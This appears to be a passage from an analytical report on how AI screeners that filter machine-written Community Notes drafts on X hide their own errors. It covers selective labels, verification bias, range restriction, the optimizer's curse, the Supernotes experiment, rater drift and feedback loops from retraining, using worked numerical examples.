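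Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, and volunteers would approve 100 if they saw them all. Screeners A and B each choose which drafts to release. In the table, a good draft is one that volunteers would approve.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts released | 60 | 30 |
| Other drafts released | 90 | 45 |
| **Approval rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Good drafts blocked | 40 | 70 |
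| **Miss rate** | **40%** | **70%** |
| Ratings used, at ten per note | 1,500 | 750 |
| Ratings per approved note | 25 | 25 |

Both approval rates are four times what random selection would achieve, but B loses nearly twice as many good drafts as A. The two also have the same number of ratings per approved note, which is Miller and colleagues' measure of efficiency.

A platform that is short of ratings might reasonably prefer B, because it leaves 750 ratings free for other notes. If volunteers used those ratings on equally promising drafts about other posts, they would approve another 30. The platform would give up some good notes on these posts in exchange.

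A screener that released drafts at random could also produce A's results. If volunteers would have approved 400 of the 1,000 drafts, a random 150 would include about 60 of those. The operator would see 150 released notes and 60 approvals, as with A, but the screener would have blocked the other 340 drafts that volunteers would have approved, a miss rate of 85%.

The approval rate also doesn't show which kinds of draft are missing. Suppose 20 of the 100 good drafts contain dissenting framings, such as the closed bridge, and the other 80 give the official figures. If A releases 58 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, it still releases 60 good drafts and its approval rate stays at 40%, but it misses 27.5% of the good drafts with official figures and 90% of those with dissenting framings.

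### Selective labels and verification bias

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term "selective labels" to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and explains the problem with an example from lending. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning in decisions on small loans. When a human loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

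An operator can use old ratings to test a stricter screener by checking whether it would have blocked notes that volunteers approved. The operator can't use them to test a more lenient screener, because volunteers never saw the extra drafts it would have released.

Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem, called verification bias, for decades. It arises when doctors check the diagnosis only in patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

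The approval rate corresponds to a medical test's positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who are ill. The miss rate corresponds to one minus the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive. If doctors biopsy only men with a high PSA level, every cancer they find will be in a man who tested positive, so the test will seem to have caught them all. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* confirms that verifying only positive cases leads researchers to overestimate sensitivity. An operator who looked only at rated notes would similarly find that every approved draft had passed the screener, and might conclude that the miss rate was zero.

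One large trial biopsied men regardless of their PSA level. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the results suggested that about 15% of men with a normal physical examination and a PSA level below 4 ng/ml may have prostate cancer. No PSA level was low enough to rule it out. Biopsies only on men above the threshold could not have produced either finding. The equivalent for notes is to release some drafts at random, regardless of the screener's score, though volunteers would then spend some of their ratings on drafts that will mostly fail.

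Verification bias remains common in studies of medical AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of ways to diagnose thyroid nodules, found that it was the most common source of bias in the studies reviewed. Laboratory confirmation was generally available only for surgically removed nodules, so the results for AI models trained and tested on those patients are probably too optimistic.

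A more alarming result comes from Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. The models learned to predict which of these patients would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

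The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on patients who had the catheter examination, but only between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing, on patients whom doctors had not tested. The scores for untested patients used a different outcome, serious cardiac events within 30 days, because nobody knew which of them had needed a procedure. That change may account for some of the drop, but it wouldn't explain why the patients the models rated as safer had more of these events.

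Schubert and colleagues explain how selection can reverse a prediction. Doctors order further tests for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore tend to have other signs of illness, and a model that sees only the ECG can learn that a normal one is dangerous. Among untested patients, a normal ECG is reassuring. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG avoided the reversal and scored about 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients.

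The same could happen with notes. An operator might release clumsily worded drafts only if their sources are excellent, so volunteers would approve many of the clumsy notes they saw. A model like ClaimOpinion, which doesn't look anything up, could learn from those verdicts that clumsy wording predicts success, and would then favour clumsy drafts with poor sources. It would still look accurate on the notes that volunteers had rated.

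The best-known statistical correction for verification bias, by Begg and Greenes, uses whatever confirmed diagnoses are available for people who tested negative. The PSA study found in simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. If doctors check 50 people who tested negative and find two who are ill, finding one more would raise the estimated number of missed patients by half.

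### What approval does establish

Volunteers' approval shows that a note has won support from both sides, and the approval rate accurately measures how often a screener's released drafts succeed. The total number of approved notes is evidence about the whole system. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes, by people and AI combined, rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. Volunteers approved these notes, so AI writing and its filters together are producing something people want.

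Approvals also put limits on the miss rate, though not very useful ones. The operator of screener A knows that volunteers approved 60 of the 150 drafts it released, but has no verdicts on the other 850. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of those is good, to 93% (850 of 910), if all of them are. If A does at least as well as a random choice, the upper limit falls to 85%. The true figure in the example, 40%, is well inside both ranges.

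Narrowing the range takes stronger assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that a model's average error over the whole population can't be determined without them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that the recorded information accounts for any link between selection and outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

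An AI screener meets the condition about records more easily than a judge or loan officer, because its operator can log everything it receives. But a fixed cutoff violates the requirement that every kind of draft have some chance of release, because drafts below the cutoff are never released.

Approvals are more useful for comparing two screeners than for judging one. D'Amour's article is a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a randomised trial of two working decision systems can reveal the difference in their errors, even though some outcomes remain hidden. The same reasoning applies to screeners. If an operator assigned 1,000 drafts at random to A and another 1,000 to B, both sets would contain about the same number of good drafts. A's notes would get 60 approvals and B's would get 30, so A must miss about 30 fewer good drafts than B, however many there are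 in total. The operator would learn this from the number of approvals, not from the approval rates, which are equal.

The comparison is valid only if raters' verdict on a note doesn't depend on which screener passed it or on what happens to other notes. Both conditions are doubtful on Community Notes, where notes compete for ratings and volunteers use what they learn from one note to judge others.

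### When a good screener looks weak

A good screener can also seem poor when operators look only at released drafts. They may check a screener by correlating its scores with the scores people later give. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the correlation over all drafts is 0.60, and the screener releases the top 15%, as A does. Among the released drafts, the correlation falls to about 0.31. Psychologists call this range restriction. The released drafts all have high scores, so the differences between their scores are small, but the other things that affect people's ratings vary as much as before. Under the usual assumptions, the new correlation is:

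correlation among released drafts = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation over all drafts, and u is the standard deviation of the screener's scores among the released drafts divided by their standard deviation among all drafts. If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.44 for the top 15%, which gives a correlation among released drafts of 0.264 / 0.842, or 0.31. The screener's score accounts for 36% of the variation in people's scores over all drafts, but only 10% among released drafts. A stricter screener would lower the correlation further, to about 0.28 if it released only the top 7.5%, as B does.

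This is an old mistake in education and hiring. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the students it admitted. An exam can separate strong applicants from weak ones very well and still rank the strong ones poorly. An operator who scrapped the screener because of a correlation of 0.31 could be discarding a useful tool.

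A screener scores every draft, so its operator can calculate u and use the formula in reverse to get from 0.31 back to 0.60. Researchers who study hiring often have to estimate u because they lack the rejected applicants' scores. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* describes one such database, in which the spread of scores among applicants was unknown in every study.

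However, the formula assumes that people's scores rise in a straight line with the screener's scores and are equally scattered around that line. Nobody can check either assumption below the cutoff. If the screener gives very low scores to good drafts about local facts, the line bends there and the corrected figure of 0.60 will be too high. The correction estimates the screener's accuracy by assuming that it handles blocked drafts the same way as released ones, which is the point in dispute.

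The simple formula for correcting range restriction also assumes that the operator selects drafts by the score itself. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* treats selection on another variable as a separate problem. The Community Writer passes its drafts through several filters, so the simple formula wouldn't fit any single filter.

### Why the top-scoring draft disappoints

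If a system writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, people will usually like it less than predicted. Every prediction contains some error, and the highest prediction is likely to be one that was too high. The chosen drafts therefore score below their predictions on average, even if the predictions for all drafts are correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the general form of this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

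Their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case in which the options really do differ:

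average overstatement = (share of the spread due to error) × (standard deviation of the predicted scores) × κ

The factor κ is how far the highest of several random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The table applies the formula to drafts whose note intercepts average 0.25 and whose predicted intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.07. Half of the variance in predicted intercepts reflects real differences between drafts, and half is error.

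| Drafts per post | Predicted intercept of the top draft | Real intercept of that draft | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Choosing by predicted score helps here, because the top-scoring draft of 100 has a real intercept of 0.34, while a random draft averages 0.25. But the top draft's predicted intercept is above the Helpful threshold of 0.40, and its real intercept is below it. Adding more drafts generally improves the winner but also widens the gap between its predicted and real intercepts, and in some cases it can make the winner worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which examines systems that pick the best of many AI outputs, notes that optimising a predicted score can raise the prediction while lowering the real value to people.

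A threshold adds to the overstatement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a system measures a change that makes things worse by one unit, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is also one unit. The system adopts the change only if it measures an improvement. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a unit.

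A more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that choosing whatever a model rates highest can systematically exploit its errors, even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

Human ratings are a good defence against this curse. Volunteers score the winning draft afresh, and the screener's error doesn't inflate their scores. An overrated draft therefore fails publicly, and the operator can see how far off the prediction was. A new survey wave provided the same check on the 2022 Birdwatch algorithm, whose measured benefit fell from 41% to 26%.

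Human raters never see the drafts that the screener underrates and withholds, such as the one about the closed bridge. Their ratings on released notes therefore show where the screener scored drafts too high, but not where it scored them too low.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust estimates before comparing them. In the table's example, this would mean halving each draft's distance from the average of 0.25, which turns a prediction of 0.43 into 0.34. If all the predictions are equally uncertain, the adjustment makes them more realistic without changing which draft wins. Otherwise, it pulls the less certain ones further towards the average. The prediction for an unusual framing, which a model has rarely seen in past notes, would often be among the least certain, so the adjustment could make that framing even less likely to win.

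### Supernotes

The *Supernotes* experiment is one of the clearest tests of a simulated jury with real people. X had published no note on 91% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed at least one. De, Bakker and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a publishable note for such posts by merging the proposed notes into one.

For each post, a language model wrote 100 drafts from the existing notes. A simulated jury, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, then predicted a note score for each draft, and the highest-scoring draft became the Supernote.

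The jury model had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 0.7, so about seven in ten of its positive predictions were correct. Precision corresponds to the approval rate and doesn't measure how many good items a model misses. The AUC is more useful here because it reflects both missed good items and wrongly accepted bad ones. However, the researchers could calculate it only from material that people had already rated, and notes that volunteers chose to write may differ from the AI's merged drafts.

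In the main experiment, 42 people compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They rated the Supernotes as significantly more helpful and preferred them 75.2% of the time. They also rated them better on quality, clarity, coverage, context and argumentativeness. This is strong evidence that such a system can write notes people like better than the existing ones.

But a post entered the experiment only if the jury predicted a score above 0.4 for its Supernote. The 75.2% therefore applies only to posts that passed this threshold. The experiment provides no evidence about the excluded posts, where the jury may have underrated good drafts.

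The predictions were also too high. Every Supernote in the experiment had a predicted score above 0.4, but their average measured score was 0.32. The best existing notes averaged 0.24, so the Supernotes kept a clear lead, but the predictions were too high by at least as much as that lead. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, since the system picked the highest of 100 predicted scores for each post and then kept only the posts where that score passed a threshold.

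### Could too few ratings explain the shortfall?

The scoring algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and with 42 participants no note could have received more than 42 ratings. A Supernote that deserved 0.40 might have scored 0.32 for that reason alone.

Li and Bakker's field test suggests how large this effect is. They recalculated note scores using only the ratings of volunteers who had rated every note on a post, which left an average of about eight ratings per note. The average score fell 16% for AI notes (from 0.25 to 0.21) and 25% for human notes (from 0.24 to 0.18). If the Supernotes experiment reduced scores by the same proportions, its measured 0.32 would have been between 0.38 and 0.43 with plenty of ratings, which would account for most or all of the shortfall.

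This estimate is rough. Li and Bakker's recalculation covered only 663 of their 1,597 posts, so some of the drop may reflect a different mix of posts. Participants in the Supernotes experiment may also have rated more notes each, or been harder to please than the volunteers on X whose ratings trained the jury.

Small changes in score have a large effect on how many notes are published. In the same recalculation, the share of AI notes reaching Helpful status fell from 13.07% to 2.40%, and the share of human notes from 18.02% to 1.89%. The average of 0.32 is therefore weak evidence that Supernotes would fail on X, where a visible post can attract many more ratings.

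Comparing the existing notes' scores in the experiment with their scores on X would help separate the two explanations. A shortage of ratings would lower the existing notes' scores too, while the jury's mistakes would affect only the Supernotes it chose. The comparison would be imperfect because a note that counts as the best on its post may owe part of its earlier score to luck. Another way to separate them is to run the simulated jury with as many ratings per note as the real participants gave, so that the algorithm shrinks the predicted and measured scores equally.

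Neither explanation affects the 75.2% preference, because participants compared two notes directly. However, Li and Bakker warn that people recruited for a study may respond partly to what they think the researchers expect. This might have favored a longer, more polished note if participants guessed that it was the new invention.

### The randomly chosen draft

The 75.2% could come from the jury's choice among drafts or from the writing itself, since a language model that merges several notes might beat the best existing note without any selection. De, Bakker and colleagues therefore compared the Supernote with a randomly chosen draft in a follow-up experiment, and participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time.

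This comparison is better evidence of the jury's skill than any number of approvals of its own choices, because people also judged a draft it hadn't selected. If its scores were worthless, the Supernote would have won about half the time. On this evidence, the jury can rank drafts of the same post better than chance.

The two results also give a rough estimate of how much the jury contributes. In a common model of paired comparisons, the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. The Supernote's odds were about 3.0 to 1 against the best existing note and 1.6 to 1 against a random draft, so a random draft would beat the best existing note at about 1.9 to 1, or 65% of the time. If the two experiments are comparable, slightly more than half of the Supernotes' advantage came from the AI's writing and the rest from the jury's selection.

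A random draft is a weak test of the jury's choice, however, because it represents the typical losing draft and not the best one. If 5 of the 99 losing drafts would have beaten the Supernote easily, a single random pick would be one of them only about 5% of the time, and the overall result would hardly change. If most of the 100 drafts merged the existing notes in similar ways, a good draft with a different account of the post would be especially easy to miss.

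The comparison tests how well the jury ranks drafts, but the system also used the jury's scores as a cutoff for posts. To find out whether the 0.4 cutoff discarded good notes, researchers would have to show people the best drafts from posts that fell below it.

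## How screening changes raters, the scoring model and later screeners

Screening also has effects after the notes it passes go out for rating. Volunteers judge a note partly by comparing it with others they have seen, the scoring algorithm uses their ratings to learn who tends to disagree with whom, and developers train new screeners on the results. Psychologists have measured how people's standards shift when bad examples become rare, though not with notes. The claims about the scoring algorithm and later screeners are this report's own derivations from X's published formula and training labels, not measurements.

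### When poor notes become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, students in the second group called many in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's standards didn't change.

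The shift appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when the share of blue dots fell suddenly, and when they asked students to be consistent and promised $10 to the five who did best. When blue dots became more common, students grew less willing to call a dot blue.

In the experiment most like rating notes, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

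Community Notes volunteers may react in the same way, though this is a conjecture. If they do, a screener that removes most poor notes would lead them to reject borderline notes they would once have accepted. The approval rate would then fall even though the notes were no worse. An operator who responded by tightening the screener would make poor notes rarer still.

The scoring formula would correct only part of such a shift. If a volunteer became equally strict about every note, the algorithm could attribute the change to the rater intercept and leave the note scores unchanged. But in the laboratory, the change was concentrated in the in-between cases. Suppose half of all notes are excellent, with an average rating of 0.9, and half are borderline, with an average of 0.7. If volunteers lower their ratings of only the borderline notes, to an average of 0.5, the overall average falls from 0.8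 to 0.7. If we ignore the penalties, the borderline notes' intercepts fall by 0.1 and the excellent notes' intercepts rise by 0.1.

Feedback can reverse the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with 51 people and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the in-between dots blue, as before. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The same thing happens when people search for rare targets. In a simulated baggage check, they missed more weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. If this carries over to notes, feedback would make volunteers more lenient, and they would approve more poor notes.

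The feedback that Community Notes gives volunteers arrives late and doesn't measure accuracy. Alimohammadi and colleagues explain that each volunteer has a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual verdict and falls when they don't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes. It is therefore unclear whether a shortage of poor notes would make volunteers stricter or more lenient.

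Later research suggests that the shift isn't universal. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor report that it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. The shift also shrank or disappeared when researchers added more extreme examples of the category that was becoming rare. A few terrible notes in the queue might therefore keep volunteers' standards steady. Volunteers on X still see such notes, because people's drafts don't pass through the AI writers' filters.

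The change on X is also much smaller than in the laboratory. In Li and Bakker's sample, 4.13% of human notes and 1.12% of AI notes ended up Not Helpful. If those rates held generally and AI wrote 41% of notes, the share of Not Helpful notes would fall from 4.1% to 2.9%. By comparison, the rare category in the dot and ethics experiments shrank to about an eighth of its original share.

### Trusting the filter

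Volunteers might instead defer to the filter and approve notes because they have already passed a check. Alimohammadi and colleagues have a model of rating that shows how this could work, although they didn't design it for AI screening. In the model, a volunteer's rating is a weighted average of their own opinion and the verdict they expect:

rating = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × expected verdict

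Suppose a volunteer thinks a note deserves 0.4 but expects a verdict of 0.9 because a screener has predicted that the note will succeed. If w, the weight on the volunteer's own opinion, is 0.8, the volunteer rates the note 0.5. In the model, w is lower for controversial notes, because disagreeing with the majority on those is riskier for a volunteer's Rating Impact. Volunteers would then defer most on the notes where independent opinions matter most.

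Volunteers' ratings changed after X introduced Rating Impact in September 2022. Among raters on the less common side of the main disagreement, the average distance of the rater factor from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. These raters also rated fewer controversial notes, relative to other raters. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, but X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and other things may have changed too. The result is evidence that raters respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that they defer to AI.

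Li and Bakker's field test from the winter of 2025–26 provides some evidence about how people rate AI-filtered notes. The AI notes had passed quality checks, and X labelled them as AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage shrank towards both extremes. In the fitted model, it disappears at a rater factor of −1, and at +1 the AI notes score 0.17 lower than human notes.

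AI notes did best on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. This suggests that raters mostly responded to what the notes contained, because trust in the label or the filter would probably have given AI notes a similar advantage on every subject. Some deference is still possible, since every AI note in the test was labelled and had passed the filter.

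### What a newcomer's ratings reveal

In the bridging formula, viewpoint affects a rating only through the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor. If a note's factor is zero, that product is zero for every rater, so the algorithm can estimate which side a rater is on only from notes that divide people.

Take a new volunteer of average leniency, and suppose the algorithm already knows the intercepts and factors of the notes they rate. Subtracting the global mean and the note intercept from each rating leaves the rater factor times the note factor, plus noise. With the 2022 penalty of 0.03 on factors, the estimate comes out on average as:

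estimated rater factor = true rater factor × S / (S + 0.03)

S is the sum of the squared factors of all the notes the volunteer has rated. One note with a factor of 0.5 adds 0.25 to S, while ten notes with factors of 0.05 add 0.025 in total, so the single divisive note is ten times as informative as the other ten combined.

A screener that favours broad appeal tends to remove the informative notes. The next table shows the effect on a volunteer whose true factor is 1 and who has rated ten notes. It assumes screened notes have factors of 0.05 in either direction and other notes have factors of 0.41, the average size Alimohammadi and colleagues found after Rating Impact began. The noise in ratings has a standard deviation of 0.30, roughly what remained unexplained in Li and Bakker's model of individual ratings.

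| Screened notes among the ten | Share of the true factor recovered, on average | Chance of estimating the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | Below 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 86% | 7% |
| 10 | 45% | 30% |

One or two divisive notes are enough to place most volunteers roughly. The serious problem comes when newcomers see hardly any.

Because of this problem, the Supernotes experiment included ten polarising notes so that the algorithm could place the participants.

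### When one side looks like everyone

If the algorithm hasn't correctly estimated newcomers' rater factors, it can count one side's approval as agreement between the sides. Suppose ten supporters of the bus lanes, all with a true rater factor of −1, rate the flat denial Helpful, and nobody else rates it. This example uses the same global mean and penalties as the earlier one with Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, and changes only the algorithm's estimates of the ten raters.

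| Estimated rater factors | Note intercept | Result at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at −1 | 0.08 | Not published |
| All ten at −0.45 | 0.25 | Not published |
| Nine at −1, one at 0 | 0.44 | Published |
| All ten at 0 | 0.49 | Published |

The ratings are identical in every row. When all ten raters are at −1, a negative note factor explains their praise. For a rater at 0, the product of the rater and note factors is always zero, so only the note intercept can explain a good rating. One misplaced newcomer has so much influence in the third row because the other nine raters' praise fits a high intercept or a negative note factor equally well, while the newcomer's rating fits only the high intercept.

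Established opponents can correct the error. If two raters with known factors of +1 mark the note Not Helpful, the intercept in the third row falls from 0.44 to 0.07. In the last row, the intercept stays at 0.49, but the note factor moves to −0.98, far outside the range in which X publishes notes. The false consensus therefore arises only when newcomers are misplaced and no established opponents rate the note. X's full algorithm also has safeguards that the toy case leaves out.

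### Why the effect is probably small today

X fits rater factors to the whole history of ratings, including many years of ratings on unscreened human notes. An established volunteer has usually rated many divisive notes, so a run of bland AI notes wouldn't erase the evidence from those earlier ratings.

Newcomers have less history, but most of the notes they see still come from other writers. According to a version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* that X may since have changed, a new rater must submit at least ten ratings before the system can count them. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of ratings in June 2026, so a typical newcomer's first ten ratings would include about two of them (the first row of the earlier table).

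Averages can hide newcomers with different habits. A volunteer who rates mainly on posts that only AI writers have covered would see far more screened notes than average. The protection would also weaken if people wrote fewer notes, because human writers supply most of the notes that place newcomers. Li and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that human writers might lose their sense of ownership if AI came to dominate, which could reduce the number of writers and perhaps of raters.

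Screened notes are not always neutral, either. In Li and Bakker's model, ratings of AI notes fall by about 0.10 for each unit the rater factor moves to the right, compared with 0.015 for human notes, so the AI notes leaned slightly left on average. If a newcomer rated only notes with a factor of −0.10, the algorithm could hardly distinguish a right-leaning rater from a strict one. Its penalties ordinarily favour viewpoint as the explanation, but with a note factor this small, that explanation would require a very large rater factor. The algorithm would therefore attribute about 95% of the newcomer's low ratings to strictness and 5% to viewpoint.

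### A rising average

Screening can also change scores through the global mean. The note intercept measures approval relative to that mean, but the threshold for Helpful status stays at 0.40. If screening removes poor notes and the average rating rises, the intercepts of all remaining notes fall. At a global mean of 0.5, a note that everyone rates Helpful can have an intercept of up to 0.5. At a global mean above 0.6, the same note's intercept would be below 0.40 and it would stay unpublished, unless its raters were stricter than average.

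The effect is probably small at present. If the Community Writer's notes receive 22% of ratings and score 0.10 higher than other notes, they raise the global mean by about 0.02. The real increase should be smaller because X also counts older ratings. Still, a note at 0.41 could lose Helpful status because other notes improved.

Li and colleagues anticipated a more general version of this problem. They pointed out that X calibrated the bridging algorithm on human writing, and that many polished AI notes could change how people rate. They suggested recording whether a person or an AI wrote each note, or adjusting the algorithm's parameters so that polish doesn't count too much.

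Screening could undermine a reform to the scoring algorithm proposed by Alimohammadi and colleagues. They would give more weight to raters whose ratings are easier to predict, including those who consistently disagree with the majority. This would protect minority raters better than rewarding agreement does, and it reduced the average prediction error on past data by 5.7%. But it's also easy to predict the ratings of someone who sees only uncontroversial notes. If the errors in predicting one volunteer's ratings had a variance of 0.04 and another's had 0.16, the first volunteer would count four times as much. With heavy screening, the algorithm would have to compare raters on notes of similar difficulty to avoid giving extra weight to people who had seen easy ones.

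### A screener that learns from its own choices

Developers train a new screener on the outcomes of earlier notes. A draft that an earlier screener blocked has no outcome, so the new model can't learn whether blocking it was a mistake. The selective labels problem therefore carries over from one model to the next.

Suppose a screener estimates the success rate of each kind of bus-lane note from past results. Notes about the closed bridge and notes with the official figures both have a true success rate of 20%. None of the first ten notes about the bridge succeeds, which happens by chance 11% of the time, while four of the first ten with official figures succeed. The screener now estimates the success rates at 0% and 40%, so it blocks every draft about the bridge.

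After 100 more notes with official figures, of which about 20 succeed, the estimate for that kind falls from 40% to about 22%. The estimate for the bridge stays at 0% because volunteers never see another note about it, so the new data correct only the overestimate. If the same screener handled 100 kinds of note, each with a true success rate of 20%, it would permanently discard about 11 of them after ten tries each.

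Real screeners learn from similar drafts instead of keeping a separate tally for each kind, so they would rarely predict exactly 0%, but they still receive more evidence about what they pass than about what they block. Models trained for overall accuracy also tend to do badly on rare categories. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on artificial data in which one category became rare. It recognised almost every example of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. People in the dot experiments had shifted the other way, seeing the rare category too often. If drafts that volunteers would approve are rare, a screener trained only for accuracy may miss many of them, although an operator can reduce this by lowering the release threshold.

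### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may take it and cause a jam. When a screener blocks a draft because it expects the draft to fail, the forecast comes true, since a draft that never reaches volunteers can't get Helpful status.

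A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own decisions produce results in the same model. The screener that blocks every note about the bridge is stable because it still blocks those notes after retraining. Its forecasts match all the outcomes in its data, but another stable screener could do better by releasing notes about the bridge and learning that 20% of them succeed.

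If an operator retrains a screener every month and its accuracy settles at a high level, this shows only that the screener fits the data it helped to create, not that it has learned what volunteers want. Performative prediction also usually leaves the outcome visible, as in the traffic jam example, but a screener hides the outcomes that would show its predictions were wrong.

### Tracing the loop in X's models

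The models that Miller and colleagues describe learn from different records, so the loop is tighter in some than in others.

| Model | What it learns from | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimOpinion | Raters' tags and the verdicts on past notes | Verdicts on drafts nobody submitted |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether past notes reached Helpful status | Verdicts on drafts nobody submitted |
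| Recent Context Rejector | The Community Writer's own recent successes and failures | Other writers' notes, and its own blocked drafts |
| Post model | Whether any writer earned a Helpful note on a post | Notes that might have succeeded if someone had written them |
| Deletion Model | Early ratings and eventual verdicts | Verdicts that deleted notes would have received |

ClaimOpinion's original labels came largely from people. When X published its training code in 2025, people still wrote nearly all notes, including many that an AI writer's filters would have blocked. If X retrained the model on newer notes, the feedback loop would strengthen, because about half of those notes come from AI writers that use the model to choose their drafts.

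X could create a similar loop without retraining ClaimOpinion, because the earn-in thresholds depend on the scores of notes that have already reached Helpful status. Suppose the scores of successful human notes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the 20th percentile is 0.2. If AI writers then produce half of all Helpful notes and submit only drafts that score above 0.6, the 20th percentile rises to 0.4. Whenever X recalculated the threshold, newcomers with a different style would find it harder to pass, even if volunteers' tastes hadn't changed.

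The Recent Context Rejector has the fastest feedback loop because it uses the latest results without retraining. If an early note about the closed bridge fails because its link is poor, it joins the list of failures, and the rejector may block a better-sourced version. This is less of a problem because the prompt restricts the rejector to specific mistakes and the list changes quickly. The Community Writer earned about 125 Helpful notes a day in June, so its 100 most recent successes cover less than a day.

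The list of failures also includes notes that the Deletion Model removed, so the Recent Context Rejector uses the Deletion Model's forecasts as evidence. If the Deletion Model wrongly removes a note about the bridge because the first few raters all supported the other explanation, the Recent Context Rejector may treat that note as a real failure.

The post model is better protected because X counts a Helpful note from any writer as a success. If the model drops a post and a person then writes a Helpful note on it, the next version can learn from the mistake.

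Human notes provide only partial protection because people don't write notes on every post that deserves one. Suppose AI writers would earn a Helpful note on 10 of every 100 posts about local transport, and people working alone on 4. If the post model drops all 100 and no other AI writer covers them, the next version will learn a success rate of 4% instead of 10%. Human notes keep the estimate above zero, but it can still stay too low. On X, 42% of posts with a Helpful note have only AI notes. If AI writers had skipped those posts, many would have been recorded as not deserving a note.

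Skipping an author's posts can affect the post model's inputs as well as its labels, because the model uses the author's record with Community Notes, and that record will show fewer successful notes.

### What would break the loop

To correct a screener's mistaken refusals, its developers need to know how raters judge drafts it would have blocked. Human notes provide some of this evidence because they aren't screened. If a resident writes about the closed bridge and volunteers approve the note, a model trained on all of Community Notes can learn that raters approve this explanation. Notes from other AI writers also help if those writers' filters differ from the Community Writer's, but they help less if all the writers use ClaimOpinion. Neither source covers drafts that only an AI would write and that every AI writer's filters block.

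Second attempts provide a little more evidence. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer's delayed retries in June led to submitted notes on 1,117 posts where it had proposed nothing before, and 58 of those posts got a Helpful note. At least some of the 58 were probably mistakes in the first pass, though users may have supplied new information or attention in the meantime. But every retry goes through the same rejectors, so a consistent error would usually block the draft again.

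X's published design therefore partly remedies the problem for posts and does less for drafts. It has no step that regularly sends rejected drafts to volunteers. It allows second notes on a random 10% of posts, but those notes must also pass every rejector first.

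## Tests that can validate a screener

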